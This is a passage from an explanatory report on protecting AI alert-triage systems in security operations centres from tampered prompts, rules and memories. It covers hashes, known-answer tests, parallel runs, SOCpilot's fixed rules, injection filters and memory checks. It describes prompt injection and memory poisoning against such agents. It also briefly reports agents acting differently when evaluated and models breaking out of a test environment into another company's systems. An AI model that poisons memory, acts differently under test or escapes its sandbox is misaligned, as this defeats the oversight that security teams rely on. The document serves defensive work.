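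| Hash or signature | Detects an edit that skipped approval | Detects tampering after signing, not before | Doesn't help, because the bad rule is genuine |
| Pinned version | Doesn't help | Stops an unannounced update | Doesn't help |
| Second-person approval | Makes one stolen account insufficient | Helps if updates go through it | Catches mistakes that the reviewer recognises |
| Expiry date | Eventually ends a planted exception | Helps if imported exceptions also expire | Ends exceptions that have outlived their reasons |
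| Separate change log | Keeps a record the intruder can't erase | Records when the update arrived | Records who made the edit |

Restricting write access means separating the accounts that use the policy from those that edit it. A triage tool has to read its prompt but rarely needs to change it. If the tool's database account could only read the prompts, a flaw like the one CodeWall reported at McKinsey would not let an outsider rewrite them. Natanzi and Tang list access control, separation of duties, approval workflows and audit logs as defenses against an insider who makes unsafe policy changes.

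A hash is a short value that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing one character of a prompt changes its hash, so a triage tool can compute the hash before processing each alert and compare it with the approved value. An intruder who can edit both the prompt and the approved value can defeat this check. A digital signature is harder to defeat, because the approver creates it with a secret key that the intruder would have to steal.

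The check has to cover everything that affects a verdict, including thresholds, saved lessons, tool descriptions and lists of trusted machines. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign partners, recommends such checks for an agent's task definitions and constraints. It also recommends keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that worked. Without an earlier version, a SOC whose check fails would have to send every alert to its analysts, and an intruder might cause the failure to overload them.

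A valid signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file is safe. Amazon's tampered coding assistant went through the company's own release process, so a signature from that process would have been valid. A SOC is better protected if it reviews each outside file, signs its own copy and loads only that copy.

Pinning a version keeps the tool on one exact release until the SOC chooses another. This delays new detection content, and a SOC that lacks a rule for a new attack will miss it. One compromise is to immediately accept updates that only add alerts and hold back any that remove, narrow or downgrade an alert.

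Approval by a second person works only if the prompt store enforces it, since at xAI someone bypassed the review process. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a procedure in which a language model drafts rules from a company's design documents and security engineers approve the draft, reject it or ask for changes. The engineers asked for small changes to both policies in the study, one for a human resources application and one for a SOC application. When GPT-4o applied the finished SOC policy to 100 inputs and 100 outputs, it judged 70 per cent of the inputs and 68 per cent of the outputs correctly. Approval evidently did not prevent frequent errors, though GPT-4o is an old model.

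A reviewer can also overlook a missing rule. In the same study, the best of four models found only 19.4 per cent of the requirements in the SOC policy that engineers had written themselves. Reviewers therefore need the previous version beside the new one. They also need a list of past alerts whose verdicts would change, because in the rubric study by Ding and colleagues, people who saw only the wording tended to prefer the damaging edits.

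Expiry dates deal with exceptions that are no longer justified, like Microsoft's old antivirus exclusions for Exchange. A travel exception for the payroll clerk could end on the day the clerk returns. Expiry dates also create regular work. A SOC with 300 exceptions and a 90-day limit would have to renew or drop more than three a day. If the reviewer renews them all without looking, the outdated exceptions stay in place.

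The change log belongs in a separate account that neither the policy's editors nor the AI system can write to. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The directorate advises holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

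### Known-answer alerts

Behaviour checks use alerts whose correct rating the SOC already knows. A known-answer alert might reproduce a past intrusion with a different user's name and a new date. The SOC sends it through the normal process, and if the system closes it, something is wrong with the policy, the model or the evidence.

Suppose an exception affects a fraction f of cases and the SOC picks n tests at random from the same mix of cases. Each test misses the exception with probability 1 − f, so all n miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test touches the exception is therefore

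P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The exception for the payroll clerk's account in the earlier example covered 40 of 10,000 daily alerts, so f is 0.4 per cent. At that rate, 200 tests have about a 55 per cent chance of including at least one that the exception covers, and 750 tests have about a 95 per cent chance. If the exception covered only a tenth of the account's alerts, f would fall to 0.04 per cent and the SOC would need nearly 7,500 tests for the same 95 per cent chance.

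A test alert can trigger the exception without the SOC noticing. Closing a harmless alert is correct, so every test has to imitate an attack. Even the approved policy in the example misses 5 per cent of attacks, so it would fail 37 or 38 of 750 tests on average, with a standard deviation of about six. The exception would add about three failures, and the total would look normal. A SOC can avoid this problem by using only test alerts that the approved policy has escalated every time in repeated runs, so that a single failure deserves investigation.

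### Tests aimed at valuable accounts

An attacker has to put the exception where the intrusion will be, so the SOC can guess where to look. Suppose the SOC lists the 200 accounts whose theft would do most harm, such as those of administrators and people who can approve payments, and runs one test on each. If the exception covers everything from one of those accounts, the tests are certain to touch it, whereas 200 random tests would have only a 55 per cent chance. The chance is lower for a quiet account. An administrator's account that produces two alerts a day has an f of 0.02 per cent, and 200 random tests would touch an exception for it about 4 per cent of the time.

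For exceptions of this kind, the aimed tests do better than the random ones if the attacker's target has a more than 55 per cent chance of being on the list. Detecting an exception limited to one type of alert requires a test for each type, so three types would take 600 tests. Some random tests are still useful because careless exceptions may involve any account. The people who can edit the policy should not be able to read the list, or an insider could write an exception that avoids every test.

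Tsegai and colleagues found that triage agents often treat an empty search as a sign of harmless activity, so a convincing test alert needs matching log entries. It also needs a label that stops automatic responses from locking out a real employee. The label must be hidden from the model, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns.

### Replaying past incidents

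After every change, a SOC can run stored alerts through the old and new policies and compare the verdicts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends using both a permanent set of cases and a fresh set, since conditions change. It defines a measure of behavioural drift,

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes that the two versions choose for case x. A change in D isn't necessarily bad, because an update may correct mistakes, but it identifies the cases that someone should inspect. *RADE* also notes that the measure misses a changed answer if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, an alert might still go to an analyst, but with a summary that plays the attack down.

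In the 10,000-alert example, the global change alters at least 322 verdicts a day, so D is at least 3.2 per cent. The scoped exception alters 6.5 a day, so D is 0.065 per cent. A replay of 2,000 random alerts would show, on average, at least 64 differences for the global change and one or two for the exception.

Natural variation can easily hide one or two differences. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents may act differently when given identical prompts because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in the environment. If a model reverses its verdict on 1 per cent of alerts when nobody has changed anything, the replay will produce about 20 differences by chance.

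The SOC can separate real exceptions from chance differences by rerunning only the alerts that differed, three times under each policy. An alert affected by a real exception should be escalated all three times under the old policy and closed all three times under the new one. If an alert's verdict varies by chance, with the same odds under both policies, the probability of this pattern is at most (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, which applies when escalation and closure are equally likely. On average, fewer than one of the 20 chance differences would show this pattern.

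Replay requires the SOC to store the evidence as it was at the time, because links stop working and old logs disappear. It also covers only the attacks the SOC discovered.

### A parallel run under the approved policy

The model may change between two runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model gave to a single word or part of a word, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 services. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly. Verdicts saved last month are therefore an unreliable baseline for testing this month's policy.

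A parallel run avoids this by rating each new alert twice at about the same time, once under the live policy and once under the last approved one. Only the live verdict takes effect. An analyst reviews alerts that the live policy closed but the approved policy would have escalated. In the example, the clerk's exception would produce an average of 6.5 such alerts on its first day, all from one account. A SOC watching only the total number of escalations needed about 56 days to detect the change.

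Running every alert twice roughly doubles the model bill. AIDA, the triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, cost about 11 cents per alert, which would be $1,100 a day for 10,000 alerts. A parallel run on a random tenth of them would cost $110 a day and have about a 96 per cent chance, within five days, of catching at least one alert closed because of the exception, ignoring chance differences between runs.

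People who can edit the live copy must not be able to edit the approved one. Both copies will still agree if they use the same tampered list of trusted machines, or if the harmful rule was properly approved. The parallel run has to receive alerts before any suppression rules are applied, or it will miss the alerts those rules close. Each approved change also resets the baseline, so small changes could add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals. Occasionally comparing the live copy with a much older version would help.

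Some suppliers keep the prompt on their own servers, so the customer cannot hash it or run an earlier version. Statistical tests on the system's answers may then be the best check available. *You've Changed* (2025) compared features such as word count and the share of long words in text collected at different times, and found that this could detect subtle prompt injection as well as a change of model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists system prompt edits among the changes that affect a model's output, along with new graphics processors, compiler settings and misrouted requests, so a customer who detected a change would not know whether it mattered.

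### Closed alerts and unusual patterns

Random review of closed alerts needs no test material and may turn up attacks that nobody thought to imitate, but it is a slow way to find a narrow exception. With the clerk's exception in place, the system closes about 9,400 alerts a day, of which 9.75 on average are real attacks, or about one in 970. In Microsoft's trial, analysts recognised 54 per cent of the threats wrongly marked harmless, so a SOC would have to review about 1,800 alerts for each attack it recognised. At the trial's 1.8 minutes per email, that would take roughly 54 hours. The approved policy would also miss about half of the attacks found.

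Reviewing a few closed alerts from each valuable account is much more efficient. The clerk's account has 40 closed alerts a day, and five of them are attacks. A random sample of five has a 51 per cent chance of including at least one attack.

Monitoring ratings by user, host and alert type takes little analyst time per group but produces its own false alarms. If a SOC watches 5,000 accounts and sets each account's limit so that chance alone exceeds it once in 1,000 weeks, it should expect five false alarms a week. Adding hosts and alert types multiplies that number. Checking mainly the groups mentioned in a recent policy edit would keep it manageable, but this relies on an accurate change log.

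Detecting lowered ratings also depends on the baseline they are compared with. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring after deployment, because inputs, models, tools and policies can all drift, and cites research suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for systems that learn. But if the baseline updates itself, lowered ratings will eventually become part of it and stop standing out. A SOC could keep both a fixed baseline and an updating one, and investigate when they diverge.

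### SOCpilot's fixed policy layer

Besides checking for a changed policy or its effects, defenders can take some decisions away from the model. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested a conventional program that applies fixed rules to a language model's proposals before an analyst sees them.

The models planned responses to 200 real, closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC. They could choose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a computer, resetting administrators' passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a computer. The program had four rules. One required isolating a computer when the evidence fitted a specific pattern of remote control, and another required collecting evidence before restoring a computer. The other two required approval to restore a computer and to isolate one. The program added missing steps and removed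 unapproved ones.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without the rules in the prompt, generating 800 plans in total. Precision here is the share of proposed actions that the analysts had also taken.

| Model | Rules in prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Precision before and after the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 83% → 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 67% → 93% |
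| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 81% → 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 81% → 97% |

Putting the rules in the prompt made GPT-5.2 slightly more compliant and Claude much less compliant. Barbieri and colleagues don't identify the cause. In Wu and Gong's study of office assistants, written rules made the same Claude model far more compliant. A SOC therefore can't assume that adding a sensible rule to a prompt will have the intended effect.

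The program removed 466 unapproved actions, 431 restorations and 35 isolations. Barbieri and colleagues emphasise that it removed none of the steps that the analysts had taken. The set-up largely guaranteed that result, because the analysts' records contained no restorations, and the 35 isolations match the number that the models had proposed but the analysts had not carried out. The analysts' perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the study had no approval logs and inferred approval for their actions from the case records.

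The program altered between 54.9 and 56.1 per cent of plans in each of three reruns. All the results come from one institution, and only the two approval rules ever applied. That is a serious limit for alert triage, where the most useful rule would force a response to dangerous evidence. SOCpilot's isolation rule does this, but none of the 200 incidents contained the pattern that triggers it. The researchers checked such rules separately, outside the main results. If a tampered triage policy closes an alert, the program may also have no response plan to check.

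Removing an unapproved action takes no analyst time but may discard a step the analyst would have wanted. The program can instead hold unapproved actions for a person to review, which would have required 466 decisions across the 800 plans.

### Filters and self-checks

Gazani and colleagues combine fixed rules with a model that checks itself. In the first layer, the log-analysis software Wazuh searches incoming records for known injection phrases, masks any it finds and shortens overlong text. In the second, the language model checks in a separate query whether the alert contains an attack on it, and later, in another, whether its response is acceptable. Blocked attempts appear on the SOC's dashboard as high-severity alerts, so analysts know that someone is trying to manipulate the system.

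The researchers planted 20 hostile texts in synthetic alerts and used Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, on their own hardware. Eight texts were meant to override the model's instructions, six to misuse its tools, three to give it a new role and three to extract data. The first layer caught three of the 20. The second caught 18, missing one override and one attempt to misuse tools.

The catch rate of 90 per cent comes from 20 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The paper gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a filter that masks genuine evidence can itself cause a missed attack. The design assesses each alert separately, and Gazani and colleagues acknowledge that it may not stop attacks that poison a memory or develop over several exchanges.

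### When someone alters the fixed rules

A fixed rule produces the same result every time, even when the rule is wrong. If someone deleted SOCpilot's isolation rule, the program would stop adding the isolation step and would record no violation, because it checks plans only against the rules it has. It rejects rule sets that contain a loop, such as two steps that must each come before the other, but it accepts rules that are too lenient. Gazani and colleagues didn't test an altered filter either, because they assume the attacker can't reach it.

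Fixed rules need the same protection as prompts, and preferably different people should manage the two, using different accounts. If one administrator can edit both, an attacker who steals that administrator's account can change both. SOCpilot already records hashes of its prompts and of the rules that translate analysts' records into actions. A SOC could also record hashes of its policy rules and keep the approved hashes elsewhere.

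An engineer can compare two versions of a small set of fixed rules completely, which is impossible with a prompt. SOCpilot's five actions allow 326 different plans if no action repeats and order matters. The remote-control pattern and each of the two approvals can be present or absent, which gives eight situations. Running all 2,608 combinations of plan and situation through the old and new rules would list every difference. An edit that added a condition, such as an exemption for one computer, would double the number of situations, but the condition would be visible in the rule file.

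### Protecting what the system remembers

Saved lessons are harder to control than prompts because analysts add them during ordinary work. In June 2026, Microsoft published guidance on AI memory that draws on vulnerabilities reported by three outside researchers. In its example, an assistant reads a document containing hidden instructions but does not act on them at first. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory.

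Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, has a filter that searches new memories for hostile instructions and removes them before saving. Another check compares each explicit save request with what the user asked for. The system also logs memory updates, and SOC analysts can search the logs or build alerts on them. Microsoft recommends recording where each memory came from, enforcing access limits with ordinary software instead of instructions to the model, and checking each memory again before using it.

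These measures apply to Copilot, and the guidance includes no test results for them. In a triage agent, the filter would probably do little against a thief with an analyst's account, who could save a false lesson in plain words without hidden instructions. Comparing the memory with the user's request wouldn't help either, because the thief makes the request. Checking a memory before use is more promising. For example, checking whether the payroll clerk was still travelling could expose a false lesson that the clerk's foreign sign-ins are harmless. This check requires a reliable travel record and another lookup for each alert.

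### What official guidance requires

Official documents increasingly mention prompts and settings. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard on AI security, requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers prompts and to assess the risks of external components. It also requires developers and operators to manage any security risk that arises when they add or change a setting. Read literally, this requirement covers raising an escalation threshold to clear a backlog.

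Under the UK's voluntary code of practice, developers should log changes to system prompts and other configuration, and publish hashes for model components, according to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The summary mentions only logging for prompts. A log lets an investigator reconstruct an edit later, but checking a prompt against a hash can stop the tool from using an edited version.

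NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The agency received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and was still discussing changes in April, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reports that the draft suggests SOCs can use AI agents to triage thousands of alerts a day without supervision.

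The six-agency guidance is more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Closing a security alert without human review does not seem low-risk. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged the use of agents in cyber defence but said organisations should be able to review the agents' actions and reverse them where necessary. Even if a SOC reopens a wrongly closed alert, the intruder has already gained time.

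### Tested defences and their costs

The official documents recommend controls but do not report testing them on alert triage. Researchers have tested a few of the other defences, mostly on related tasks.

| Defence | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits, signatures, pinning and approvals | Recommended; familiar from ordinary software | Slower edits, later updates and keys to protect |
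| Known-answer alerts | Recommended by the arithmetic; no trial on a tampered triage policy | Realistic evidence for every test |
| Replay before a change | Similar validation failed to stop damaging edits in the rubric study | Stored evidence and repeated runs |
| Parallel run | Worked example only | Up to twice the model bill |
| Review of closed alerts | Trial measured how often analysts spot planted errors | About 54 hours per attack recognised in the example |
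| Broadness check on learned rules | Tested against rules that were too strict | Extra model calls for each new rule |
| SOCpilot's fixed rules | Tested on 200 real incidents from one SOC | Writing and guarding the rules |
| Filter and self-checks | Tested on 20 planted texts | Two more model calls per alert |
| Microsoft's memory checks | Described by the supplier without results | More lookups and logs to search |

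Most of these measures require extra logging, which is easy to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents' long reasoning and large inputs produce bulky, repetitive logs that are hard to extract useful information from. Storing every prompt version, piece of evidence and verdict for 10,000 alerts a day will take planning, and staff need to be able to search those records during an incident.

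The model calls are cheap by comparison. At AIDA's price, 200 aimed tests a day would add $22 to the cost of a parallel run on a tenth of the alerts. Analysts' time to investigate the disagreements and the engineering work to keep the tests realistic would cost extra.
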